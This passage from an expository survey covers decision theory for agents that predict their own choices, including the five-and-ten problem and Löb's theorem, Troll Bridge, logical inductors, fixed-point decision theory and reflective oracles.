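Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, argues that Hájek overlooks the best version of the thesis because he concentrates on easy choices, such as a diner's choice of wine, where it rarely matters whether the person has a credence about what they will choose. Her main case, taken from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, is someone who is considering running a marathon but has kept only about 30 per cent of their past exercise resolutions. Believing that they will keep to the training goes against the evidence, but if they believe they probably won't, it is hard to see how they can sincerely resolve to do it.

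Vavova compares this with a runner who would certainly do the training but has only a 30 per cent chance of winning a place in the marathon's entry lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both runners. But the first runner would be wrong to regard their chances as the second does, because keeping to the training, unlike winning a lottery, is up to them. Someone who treats their own effort as a matter of luck may also try less hard.

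She concludes that deliberation "complicates" prediction but does not eliminate it. People trying to quit smoking should know how often others fail, because the number may persuade them to arrange support or wait for a less stressful month. But they should not treat the failure rate as settling whether to try.

Vavova leaves open what credence the runner should have, but sketches two possibilities. The first is that the runner may be more confident than the 30 per cent record suggests, because statistics about free agents' decisions do not bind them. But if everyone with that record became more confident for that reason alone, they would be overconfident on average. Her second suggestion, that the record is weaker evidence than the lottery odds, is more promising. A runner can change the conditions that produced the record, for instance by joining a club or hiring a coach, but cannot change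 the lottery.

### Planning around a later choice

Most of the dispute is about the choice an agent is making now, not its later choices. Levi allows an agent at one stage of a plan to have credences about what it will choose at the next, because it is not yet choosing between the later options. Joyce likewise gives special status only to an agent's beliefs about the actions it is deliberating about now. Frank Ramsey made the same distinction in 1929. In a passage that Liu and Price quote, he said people can treat their future actions as an intellectual problem, as when they ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?"

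The agreement is not complete. Rabinowicz reports that Spohn seems to have considered extending the thesis to later actions, and the philosopher Frederic Schick suggested doing so for the weak thesis. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a friend who predicts that he will gamble away a windfall. He agrees that the money would be better spent on other things, such as repairs, but says that anyone who knows him would make the same prediction. His attitude is flawed because he is speculating about something that is his to decide. But his prediction may still be accurate, and he could use it by asking someone else to hold the money.

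The tenant considering the two-year lease can therefore have a credence about whether they would accept the job abroad, even if Levi is right about present choices. His thesis causes a problem only if signing the lease would affect that later decision, because then an overall credence in taking the job could imply a credence in signing, as with the commuter's chance of being late.

The tenant can avoid this by using conditional credences. Suppose the landlord offers $1,200 for signing and charges $3,000 for leaving early, and the tenant thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that they would leave for the job if they signed. Leaving aside the value of the job and the flat to them, signing has an expected value of $1,200 − 0.2 × $3,000 = $600. The calculation does not use the probability that they will sign. Rabinowicz points out that an agent could have such conditional credences without any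 credence in the action itself.

This method fails if the tenant is already certain they will not sign, because the standard definition of conditional probability then requires dividing by zero, as it did in Newcomb's problem.

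## How can an agent evaluate an action it will not take?

The usual formula for expected utility breaks down for any action that an agent is certain it will not take. Suppose an agent has to choose between A and B and knows that it will choose A. It gives B a probability of 0, so it also gives a probability of 0 to the combination of B and any result R. The conditional probability it needs is then

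P(R | B) = P(R and B) / P(B) = 0/0,

which has no value. The agent cannot compare A with B, even if B is obviously better.

A tenant who has firmly decided not to sign a lease can still read it and see what signing would cost. A rule that an agent could use to reason this way about its own choices is surprisingly hard to write down. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own program needs such a rule for every decision, since it is always certain of its choice. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a bounded agent may need one too, because it can work out its choice before it acts.

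If an agent gives every action a positive probability, it can calculate the expected value conditional on each one, but the results can still be wrong. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent is almost certain to take an action worth 5, and will take another action, worth 10, only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits. If the agent supposes it takes the better action, it has to conclude that it is damaged, and it would then pay a large sum to have itself reset. If a reset costs 8, it values the better action at 10 − 8 = 2 and takes the worse one. This value depends on what might cause the agent to take the action, but it should depend only on the action's consequences.

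### Five dollars or ten

An agent that relies on proofs instead of probabilities never divides by zero, but it can make a similar mistake. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent and its world are both short programs, and each can refer to the other's code.

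```
World:  if the agent takes 10, pay 10
        if the agent takes 5, pay 5

Agent:  for a fixed time, look for proofs of sentences of the form
          "if the agent takes 5, the world pays x, and
           if the agent takes 10, the world pays y"
        if a proof turns up with x greater than y, take 5
        otherwise, take 10
```

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the agent has enough time to search, it always takes the 5. This is surprising because the agent takes the 5 only if it can prove that the 5 yields more, so it seems that it should take the 10.

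The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □P mean that P is provable from some fixed set of axioms, such as Peano arithmetic. Löb's theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P.

The axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only if they also prove P. This is surprising because good axioms seem like they should prove that statement for every P, including false ones.

The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then P" is also provable, and so is "S is provable", because anyone can check a proof. P follows from these two, so P is provable. By the theorem's assumption, P is then true. This argument proves "if S is provable, then P", which is equivalent to S. S is therefore provable, and P follows.

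To apply the theorem to the agent, let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, the world pays 5, and if the agent takes 10, the world pays 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent has time to find. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the 5.
2. The world then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the 10. In formal logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
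4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so the axioms can prove it too.
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove P. An agent that searches for long enough finds a proof and takes the 5.

This is a *spurious proof*. It validly proves that an action has a bad outcome, but the conclusion is true only because the agent does not take that action. The axioms also prove that the world pays 10 if the agent takes the 10, which follows directly from the world's code. The two conclusions don't contradict each other, because together they imply only that the agent does not take the 10, which is true.

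### Why more thinking does not help

The agent would have done better with less time, because it would have stopped searching before it found the spurious proof and would have taken the 10. It cannot discover a mistake by searching longer, because P is true and its proof is valid. Experience won't help either, since the agent takes the 5 every time, receives the $5 it expected and never sees what the 10 would have paid.

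Demski and Garrabrant admit that their example is slightly rigged, because the agent needs a proof to take the 5 but not to take the 10. They also consider an agent that looks for any proof of what both actions pay, starting with the shortest, and acts on the first one it finds. This agent takes the 10, because the true payoffs follow from the world's program in a few lines. But suppose someone rewrites that program to do the same thing in a much more complicated way. The proof of the true payoffs becomes longer, while the spurious proof hardly changes because it bypasses the details, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

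People can hold equally absurd beliefs about actions they will not take. Someone who always takes the $10 might think, "If I took the $5, I would have to be blind." This belief is harmless because it counts against the worse option. The agent in the example has an absurd belief about the better option, which keeps it from taking that option and discovering its mistake. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making involves something no one yet knows how to formalise.

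### Bets that never pay out

A logical inductor, the market whose prices serve as credences, can learn from experience without waiting for proofs. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows that it may still fail to learn that the 10 is better. His agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day. It takes the 5 if the market's expected payoff is higher conditional on taking the 5 than conditional on taking the 10, and otherwise it takes the 10.

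The trouble is that a conditional bet on what the 10 would pay returns the trader's stake if the agent takes the 5. Traders can build such a bet from ordinary tickets. To bet 90 cents that the world will pay nothing if the agent takes the 10, a trader buys one ticket for "the agent takes the 10 and the world pays nothing" and nine-tenths of a ticket for "the agent takes the 5". At prices that make the conditional probability 90 per cent, the two purchases cost 90 cents in total. If the agent takes the 5, the second purchase pays 90 cents, so the trader breaks even.

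Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. Every day, this trader spends it on conditional bets that keep the expected payoff of the 5 accurate and the expected payoff of the 10 lower than that, so the agent takes the 5. The trader's bets about the 5 were accurate and its bets about the 10 are void, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. The other traders cannot profit from its mistake about the 10, because no bet on the 10 ever pays out, and they are too poor to change the price.

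The market is still a logical inductor by Garrabrant and colleagues' definition, since no efficient trader can exploit it. Garrabrant's result shows that some logical inductors hold this false view, so the definition does not guarantee good decisions. The result does not show that most logical inductors would hold it.

A reader of Garrabrant's post suggested giving the other traders enough money to keep the probability of each action above some minimum. Another reader replied that this would not work, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the 10, whatever probability the market assigns to that action.

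### Doing what one has proved one will not do

The *chicken rule* prevents spurious proofs by having the agent immediately do anything it proves it will not do. Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem follows this rule, and its axioms prove that it does not take the 10. The agent then takes the 10. The axioms can also prove this, by tracing the program, so they are inconsistent. If the axioms are consistent, they therefore never prove that the agent does not take the 10. They also never prove that the agent gets nothing if it takes the 10, because together with the easy proof that it gets $10 if it does, this would imply that it does not take the 10.

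A more powerful search for proofs can solve the five-and-ten problem without the chicken rule. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes an agent with an oracle that reports whether a sentence has a proof of any length. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks its actions in order and takes the first one that provably leads to that outcome.

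In the five-and-ten problem, the agent first looks for an action that provably leads to $10. Suppose it checks the 5 before the 10. Taking the 5 provably leads to $5, so it could also provably lead to $10 only if the axioms proved that the agent does not take the 5. But then the agent would take the 5 at once, and the axioms would be inconsistent. So the agent finds no such proof and moves on to the 10, which does provably lead to $10, and takes it. Soares and Fallenstein credit the general form of this argument to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

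This agent cannot be misled about its own options, but the same procedure can recommend the wrong output for another program. Suppose a program can output High, Medium or Low, for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and its code always outputs Low. One can prove from the axioms that it does not output Medium. Since anything follows from a falsehood, one can also prove that it gets 3 if it outputs Medium. If the procedure checks Medium before High, it recommends Medium. High is clearly the best output on the list of payoffs, even though one could argue that such a program has no options. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

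The procedure also needs an oracle that no real agent has, and it works only if an action's outcome is provable. Logical inductors have a similar limit. One reader of Garrabrant's post noted that they handle the simple five-and-ten problem correctly if their prices follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and give every sentence already proved a probability of 1. But the payoffs of both actions are easy to prove in that problem. Logical inductors are meant for agents that cannot prove the payoffs and have to estimate them from experience, and this result does not help those agents.

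### Learning by exploring

An agent can also correct a false belief about an action by trying it. *Exploration* means occasionally taking actions that do not look best, to learn what they lead to. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes each action at random on a small share of days and follows its usual rule on the rest. On some exploring days it takes the 10, and the rich trader loses money on its bets against the 10, so it cannot keep making them forever. In the long run, the agent takes the 10 on all but the small share of days when it explores.

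Demski and Garrabrant note that exploration works only if the agent cannot predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it might treat the days it explores as a special case and learn nothing from them about ordinary days. One way to keep exploration unpredictable is a probabilistic version of the chicken rule, in which the agent takes a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

Exploration can be disastrous if some mistakes are irreversible. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021) gives the example of a button that destroys the world. An agent that has to explore will eventually press it. Demski prefers an agent that experiments only when it expects the information to be worth the risk, but such an agent may never test a false belief that an action is dangerous.

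Even when exploration is safe, it may mislead the agent, because an action taken at random can have different effects from the same action taken regularly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. An applicant who would steal only as a rare random experiment might get the job, because the interviewer might not foresee the theft or might not think a single lapse worth punishing. The applicant would then conclude from the experiment that stealing is profitable, even though someone who intended to steal regularly would not get the job.

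Garrabrant makes the same point with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows only what the agent knows. Suppose the agent receives the note it takes, plus $100 multiplied by the market's probability that it takes the 5. Suppose also that the agent explores by taking its less common action on 1 per cent of days, and that the market cannot predict which days.

| The agent usually takes | Market's probability of the 5 | Total from taking the 5 | Total from taking the 10 |
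|---|---|---|---|
| the 5 | 0.99 | $5 + $99 = $104 | $10 + $99 = $109 |
| the 10 | 0.01 | $5 + $1 = $6 | $10 + $1 = $11 |

Whatever the agent usually does, it gets $5 more on days when it takes the $10. It therefore learns to take the $10 and ends up with about $11 a day instead of $104.

A causal decision theorist would not count this as a failure, for the same reason they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But the agent chooses by conditional probabilities, as evidential decision theorists recommend, and evidential decision theorists would want it to take the 5. Exploration makes the agent act like a causal reasoner by removing the correlation between its action and the prediction. The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate the agent. The agent's random defections do not affect the opponent's predictions, so they earn a higher payoff and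 the agent learns to defect. The opponent then learns to expect defection, and the agent loses the benefits of cooperation.

### Changing the output in the model

An agent can also avoid spurious proofs by reasoning about simpler programs instead of itself. It evaluates each option by working out how much money a program that always takes that option would get. These programs don't search for proofs, so the argument from Löb's theorem does not apply to them. The agent finds that the program that always takes the $10 gets $10 and the one that always takes the $5 gets $5, so it takes the $10.

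This method is close to what causal decision theorists do when they cut the arrows leading into an act in a causal graph. Like causal decision theory, it therefore favours defecting against an identical twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the agent replaces only itself in its model and leaves the twin unchanged.

Soares and Fallenstein point out another problem with treating a decision as a single point that one can change without disturbing anything else. A real agent is made of many parts, such as transistors or neurons, and it may overheat if some choices take more computation than others. A model that shows only the choice leaves this out.

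To get cooperation between twins, the agent could change its algorithm's output everywhere the algorithm appears. In a diagram by Soares and Fallenstein, both twins' actions depend on one algorithm, so changing its output changes both actions and makes cooperating look better.

To draw such a diagram, the agent has to recognise its own algorithm even if it is written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. It also has to deal with programs that are related to its own but aren't copies. For instance, an opponent might do the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise, or might base its choice on a rough model of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein know of no general rule for how changing the output of one algorithm should affect other algorithms.

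### An agent that will not cross a bridge

Sam Eisenstat's Troll Bridge problem is a harder test for these repairs. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Staying is worth 0 and crossing safely is worth 10, but if the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses and the agent's axioms are inconsistent. The agent crosses if it can prove that crossing is worth 10, and otherwise stays. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a problem of this form with slightly different payoffs. The agent can reason as follows.

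1. Suppose the agent crosses. Then its axioms prove that crossing is worth 10.
2. The axioms also prove that the agent crosses, because one can check this by running its program. They therefore prove that the bridge survives, and hence that they are consistent.
3. By a theorem of Gödel's, only inconsistent axioms can prove their own consistency. So the axioms are inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.

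The agent has now proved that crossing is worth −10, so it stays. Staying may be reasonable for an agent that acts only on proof, since it cannot prove that its axioms are consistent. But its reasoning is strange, because it treats crossing as if that could make arithmetic inconsistent. If the axioms are consistent, as mathematicians believe, the agent could cross and nothing would happen to the bridge.

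An agent that weighs probabilities also stays, even though it would cross if it thought an explosion was unlikely enough. Suppose it takes any action to which it assigns probability 0 (the chicken rule), and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected utility. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose there is a proof that crossing is worth −10. An agent that respects proofs then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it could cross only because of the chicken rule, in which case crossing would be worth −10. The claim is therefore true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem it is provable, so the agent accepts the proof and stays.

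The agent would refuse to cross even if the explosion left it only a millionth of a unit worse off, because it is certain that the explosion would happen. Random exploration does not help, since the troll can treat exploring as a bad reason to cross too. An agent using a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 every time, and then stop when it finds the proof.

Some readers of the problem find the agent's reasoning sound. If it would cross only after proving itself consistent, and only an inconsistent agent could prove that, then crossing would be a bad sign. But this kind of reasoning could rule out almost any action. A chess player considering an unusual move should work out how the opponent could reply. A player who instead thinks "I would have to be mad to play that, so I would play the rest of the game badly" may reject a good move only because they do not expect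 to play it.

How far the problem affects bounded agents is also debatable. The argument assumes that an agent believes whatever is provable, but a bounded agent may not have found the proof yet. The argument's defenders reply that the agent only has to find this one proof eventually and respect it. An agent that learns purely from rewards, without any logic, may avoid the problem. Demski notes that if such an agent starts out expecting the bridge to be safe, it crosses, finds it safe and keeps crossing. If it starts out pessimistic, it may never learn to cross. Demski considers this less worrying than Troll Bridge itself, where an agent that respects logic refuses to cross whatever it believed at the start.

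### Reasoning from an impossible supposition

Soares and Fallenstein think a theory of *logical counterfactuals* is missing. These are claims about what would happen if a computation gave an output that it does not give. People seem to understand some of these claims. For example, many computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. If P equalled NP, much of the encryption on the internet would fail. That claim would still seem right after someone proved that P ≠ NP, even though the supposition would then be a known contradiction, from which anything follows in ordinary logic.

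A theory of logical counterfactuals would have to specify which laws of logic to give up, and which other facts to keep, when supposing that a program outputs something it does not. Soares and Fallenstein are not sure that these questions have answers. One informal conjecture was that a claim about an untaken action is reasonable if it has a much shorter proof than competing claims. Troll Bridge is a counterexample, because there is a fairly short proof that the bridge would explode if the agent crossed, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture* argues that we should trust our intuition that it would not.

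Demski proposes looking for rules that counterfactual beliefs should obey instead of a procedure that determines the correct ones. The laws of probability similarly limit which credences an agent can hold together without determining how likely rain is. One rule is that a counterfactual belief about an action must come true if the agent takes that action. Demski also argues that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from any agent whose counterfactual expectation for an action differs from its conditional expectation. So the two should be equal, as evidential decision theorists would want, but the agent should not calculate one from the other.

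This separation could let the agent cross the bridge. Suppose its counterfactual and conditional expectations for crossing are both 10. The argument against crossing begins by supposing a proof that crossing is worth −10. Under that supposition, the conditional expectation falls to −10, but the counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. The agent would then cross because it expected a good result. That is not a bad reason, so the bridge would survive. The supposed proof no longer makes its conclusion true, so Löb's theorem does not apply. Without a proof that crossing is bad, both expectations can remain at 10.

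Demski has not constructed an agent that works this way, and the main obstacle is again that no one observes the results of untaken actions. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the small box holds $1, and the big box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to leave the small box. An agent that leaves the small box and gets $10 may conclude that it would have got $11 by taking both. If it treats this as a fact, a trader who bet that taking both would pay only $1 probably loses the bet. If the bet were conditional on the agent taking both, the trader would get the stake back and could try again. Demski therefore wants to make conditional bets basic instead of building them from ordinary tickets, which would mean giving up the usual formula for conditional probability.

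Jessica Taylor, who helped develop logical induction, has suggested two accounts that don't require the agent to suppose something impossible. In one, there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Before it acts, the agent doesn't know what it will do, and it can consider what follows from each possible action. This suits a bounded agent that has not finished thinking, but spurious proofs can still mislead it, so it probably needs something like the chicken rule.

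Taylor later preferred the view that an agent's program depends on its whole policy, so an agent that acted differently would have a different program. Suppose a robot reads its own code, program A, and takes the $5. If it had taken the $10, it would have been running a different program and would have read that program's code instead. A proof that program A takes the $5 therefore doesn't contradict the supposition that the robot takes the $10, because under that supposition the robot isn't running program A.

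The difficulty is that a world where the robot runs a different program may differ in other ways. Suppose the robot has found many times that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. A program that goes right despite this experience might be most likely to exist in a world where going right usually yields 100. If the robot imagines that world, it may go right. Taylor replies that logical counterfactuals are even stranger, because they require supposing that a program built to choose the best option chooses a worse one. Taylor does not claim to have a finished theory, but thinks that imagining a different program is more likely to lead to one because it never requires reasoning from a contradiction.

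## What if a prediction about oneself affects whether it comes true?

The tenant with the two-year lease planned around a 20 per cent chance of leaving for a job abroad. Unlike a forecast of rain, this prediction may affect whether it comes true. A tenant who expects to leave might not buy furniture or get to know the neighbours, and would then find it easier to go.

Let p be an agent's credence that it will carry out a plan, and let f(p) be the chance that it does so when it has that credence. A *fixed point* is a value of p for which f(p) = p, so the prediction is correct even after accounting for its own influence. If the credence has no influence, f(p) is the same for every p and there is exactly one fixed point. If it has some influence, there may be several fixed points or none.

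### Predictions that make themselves true

Suppose someone plans to swim in the sea every morning in January, and will do it only if at least two of three friends join in. The friends decide independently, and each joins with a probability equal to the swimmer's own credence in the plan, because they find confidence persuasive. The chance that all three join is p³, and the chance that exactly two join is 3p²(1 − p), so

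f(p) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = p²(3 − 2p).

Setting f(p) equal to p gives either p = 0 or (2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so the fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. A swimmer who is certain of giving up, one who thinks the chances are even, and one who is certain of succeeding would all be right.

Only 0 and 1 are stable. A swimmer with a credence of 0.6 has a 0.65 chance of success. If they notice this and raise their credence to 0.65, the chance rises to 0.72, and further corrections take it to 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97. From 0.4, the same process lowers the credence towards 0. The slope of f is 6p(1 − p), which is 1.5 at p = 1/2 and 0 at both ends. Each correction therefore multiplies a small distance from 1/2 by about 1.5, but almost eliminates a small distance from 0 or 1.

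### Predictions that make themselves false

For Bob, the rebel who defies any prediction he sees, f(p) is 1 when p is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Every credence is wrong, and so f has no fixed point, because he is certain to act when the credence is below 1/2 and certain not to when it is 1/2 or more.

If f is continuous, it must have a fixed point. For a single credence, f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1, so the graph of f starts on or above the diagonal, where f(p) = p, and ends on or below it. A continuous curve must meet the diagonal, but Bob's map jumps over it. Brouwer's theorem extends this result to any finite number of credences that influence one another. A discontinuous map can also have a fixed point. For example, a map that jumps from 0 up to 1 at p = 1/2 has fixed points at 0 and 1.

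If the chance changed slightly less abruptly with Bob's credence, there would be a fixed point. Suppose the chance f(p) falls in a straight line from 1 at p = 0.49 to 0 at p = 0.51. Then a credence of exactly 0.5 is correct. But the slope there is −50, so a credence of 0.501 gives a chance of 0.45. Bob could not reach the fixed point by repeatedly correcting his credence to match the chance.

In 1954, economists used Brouwer's theorem in this way to answer the worry that public forecasts of human behaviour must fail because people react to them. They showed that if people's reactions vary continuously with the forecast, some public forecast is correct. Herbert Simon made this argument for elections in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made it for economic forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*.

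For example, suppose a candidate would get 55 per cent of the vote if there were no forecast, but loses half a point for every point a published forecast is above 50. If a pollster publishes 55 per cent, the candidate gets 52.5. If the pollster publishes 53.3 per cent, the candidate gets 53.3. To find this number, the pollster has to know how voters will react, and the theorem does not provide that information.

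### Decisions that survive being made

A pollster might not care which of several forecasts to publish if each would come true once published, but an agent predicting its own choice usually cares which prediction comes true. Suppose an agent can take one of two boxes. A predictor put $10 in box A if it foresaw that the agent would take A, or $1 in box B if it foresaw that the agent would take B, and left the other box empty.

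In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that agents should choose *ratifiable* options. An option is ratifiable if it still looks at least as good as the alternatives, assuming the agent has finally decided on it. If the agent has decided on A, the $10 is probably in A, so taking A looks best. But if the agent has decided on B, A is probably empty, so taking B looks best. Both options are therefore ratifiable, and the test does not favour A even though it pays ten times as much.

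Jeffrey wanted evidential decision theory to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and that is the only ratifiable decision there. Deciding to take only the opaque box is not ratifiable because an agent that has made that decision should expect to find $1,000,000 in the box, and would do better still by taking both.

In other problems, no definite option passes the test. *Reflective Oracles* describes a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If the second player is good at predicting the first, the first player's decision to play heads is evidence that the second will play tails, so the first would rather play tails. Deciding on tails leads to the same problem, but deciding to toss a coin passes the test.

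### Revising one's credence step by step

The philosopher Brian Skyrms described how an agent might arrive at such a decision in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). His deliberator starts with credences about its own choice, which Levi and Spohn would not allow. It calculates the expected utility of each option and becomes somewhat more confident that it will choose the ones that look better than average. This change is evidence about what a predictor or another player will have expected, so the deliberator recalculates the expected utilities and repeats the process until its credences stop changing.

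Suppose the agent facing boxes A and B has credence p that it will take A, and trusts the predictor so much that it always has the same credence that the predictor foresaw A. Then A has an expected utility of 10p and B has 1 − p, which are equal when p is 1/11. A simple rule for revising the credences is to multiply the credence in each option by its expected utility, then rescale them to add up to 1.

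| Starting credence in taking A | After one step | After two steps | After three steps | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.99 | A, for $10 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | almost 0 | B, for $1 |

The outcome depends on where the agent starts. An agent that starts at 0.05 ends up with $1, even though every step was a reasonable response to its evidence. The advantage for a bounded agent is that each step uses only its current credences and the utilities they imply, so it does not have to find all the fixed points first.

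### Choosing the best fixed point

The alternative is to choose the best fixed point. Abram Demski describes a theory of this kind in *FixDT*, short for "fixed-point decision theory", and credits the name to Scott Garrabrant. The agent starts with a map from each set of probabilities it might adopt to the probabilities that would then be accurate. It must adopt a fixed point of this map, and if there are several, it must choose the one with the highest expected utility.

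With the two boxes, a credence of 1 in taking A is a fixed point worth $10, so the agent adopts it whatever its first guess was. In Newcomb's problem, Skyrms's deliberator moves towards taking both boxes, because taking both always looks $1,000 better given its current credences. FixDT can instead select the fixed point where the agent is certain to take one box and the predictor has filled it. An agent that believes another player's probability of cooperating is tied to its own can also select a fixed point where both are likely to cooperate.

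The theory has no separate step in which the agent acts. For example, a robot's motor might turn on with whatever probability the robot assigns to that event. The robot then turns on the motor by settling on a high probability that the motor will turn on.

Demski doubts that an agent could learn the right map from experience, because it only sees what happens at the fixed points it selects. Suppose the swimmer's true map is p²(3 − 2p), but they give equal weight to that map and to a false one, in which the chance of success is always half their credence. The average of the two maps has only one fixed point, at 0, so the swimmer expects to fail and does. Both maps predict failure at that credence, so the swimmer has no reason to abandon the false one. Similarly, the rich trader who kept an agent from taking the $10 note was never corrected.

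Demski thinks agents may be able to learn stable fixed points. If the swimmer's credence is near 1, the true chance is even closer to 1, so hypotheses that push the credence up do well. Unstable fixed points are harder to learn because hypotheses that push the credence away from them do better. But a stable fixed point may be terrible even when there is an excellent unstable one.

### Is this wishful thinking?

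Believing something because it would be good if it were true is usually wishful thinking. Someone planning a picnic does not improve the weather by being more confident of sunshine. FixDT differs because the agent uses its preferences only to choose between beliefs that would each be accurate if adopted. Evidence cannot settle this choice, because what it supports depends on which belief the agent adopts. William James gave a similar example in *Is Life Worth Living?* (1895), in which a climber who has to make a dangerous leap is more likely to succeed if he is confident that he will.

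This defence depends on the agent being right about its own map. Suppose a person with credence p that they will keep a resolution has a chance f(p) = 0.2 + 0.3p of keeping it. The only fixed point is 2/7, or about 0.29, and if they were certain of success, they would succeed only half the time. Vavova's runner, who had kept about 30 per cent of past exercise resolutions, might be such a person. But the runner would have the same record if they had the swimmer's map and had usually started with a credence of about 0.36. People may be tempted to assume they have the swimmer's map because it has a fixed point at 1, so they can still be guilty of wishful thinking about how much their beliefs can achieve.

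A short post, *On decision-prediction fixed points*, goes further. It recommends adopting the most productive self-fulfilling beliefs, and suggests that people who predicted themselves well enough would not suffer from weakness of will. This works only if a good self-fulfilling belief is available. A commenter replied that someone can correctly predict that they will stay in bed and still stay there while wishing they would get up.

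Demski also discusses giving up some accuracy for a better result. In the example, a news network forecasts how many banks will suffer runs, and the forecasts frighten depositors. There are usually about 5 per cent more runs than forecast, so honest reporters keep raising their numbers, which causes more runs. The executives tell them to report 10 per cent less than they expect, which means publishing an inaccurate forecast rather than choosing between accurate ones. Demski objects that the reported numbers are no longer probabilities in any useful sense, and that viewers may learn to add the 10 per cent back.

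### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

These theories take the map as given, but an agent that reasons about a world of programs, including itself, has to work it out. The map may not be continuous, because programs can switch abruptly at a threshold, as Bob does. In *Reflective Oracles*, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano deal with this by allowing randomness exactly at the threshold.

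A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may consult the oracle too. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of saying yes.

Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and at that value the rules allow a random answer. Mixing resolved the Simplified Adversarial Offer in a similar way, and the logical inductor's price for a sentence about its own price also settled at the threshold.

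Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that such an oracle exists for all programs at once by using Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to maps that assign a range of values to a single point. Allowing any probability at the threshold fills the gap in Bob's graph with a vertical line that crosses the diagonal.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating its world. Such a simulation might include the agent itself and so never finish. Suppose the utilities of actions 0 and 1 are u₀ and u₁, both between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. If u₀ is 0.8 and u₁ is 0.6, the probability is 0.4, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes action 0. The utilities may depend on what other agents do, even if those agents consult the same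 oracle about this one.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. They also prove that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. The oracle's answers therefore determine which equilibrium the agents play. In the problem with boxes A and B, the agent would take the $10 with one reflective oracle and the $1 with another.

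Programs that might run forever require a further rule. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) defines the oracle so that it must treat the probability of a 1 as some fixed value between 0.3 and 0.5. The oracle can split the missing 0.2 between the two outputs in any proportion.

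### Players who learn to predict each other

The 2015 proof shows that agents with a shared oracle can be in equilibrium, but it doesn't show that they can learn to reach one. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in a repeated game come to predict each other, and to play approximately a Nash equilibrium, if each gives some probability to what the others actually do. This condition, which they called a "grain of truth", is hard to satisfy because each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others. If the others add that strategy to those they consider possible, their own best strategies change, and the first player may not have considered the new ones possible.

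Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, solve this problem with reflective oracles. They consider every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. This set contains all computable strategies and the best strategies for players who are uncertain which strategy in the set the others use. Players with such beliefs converge to approximate equilibrium in any computable repeated game whose rules they know.

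Ordinary Bayesian players may explore too little if they do not know the game, or even that other players exist. Wyeth and colleagues prove convergence for players who use *Thompson sampling*. These players pick a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to their credence in it, and act for a while as if it were true.

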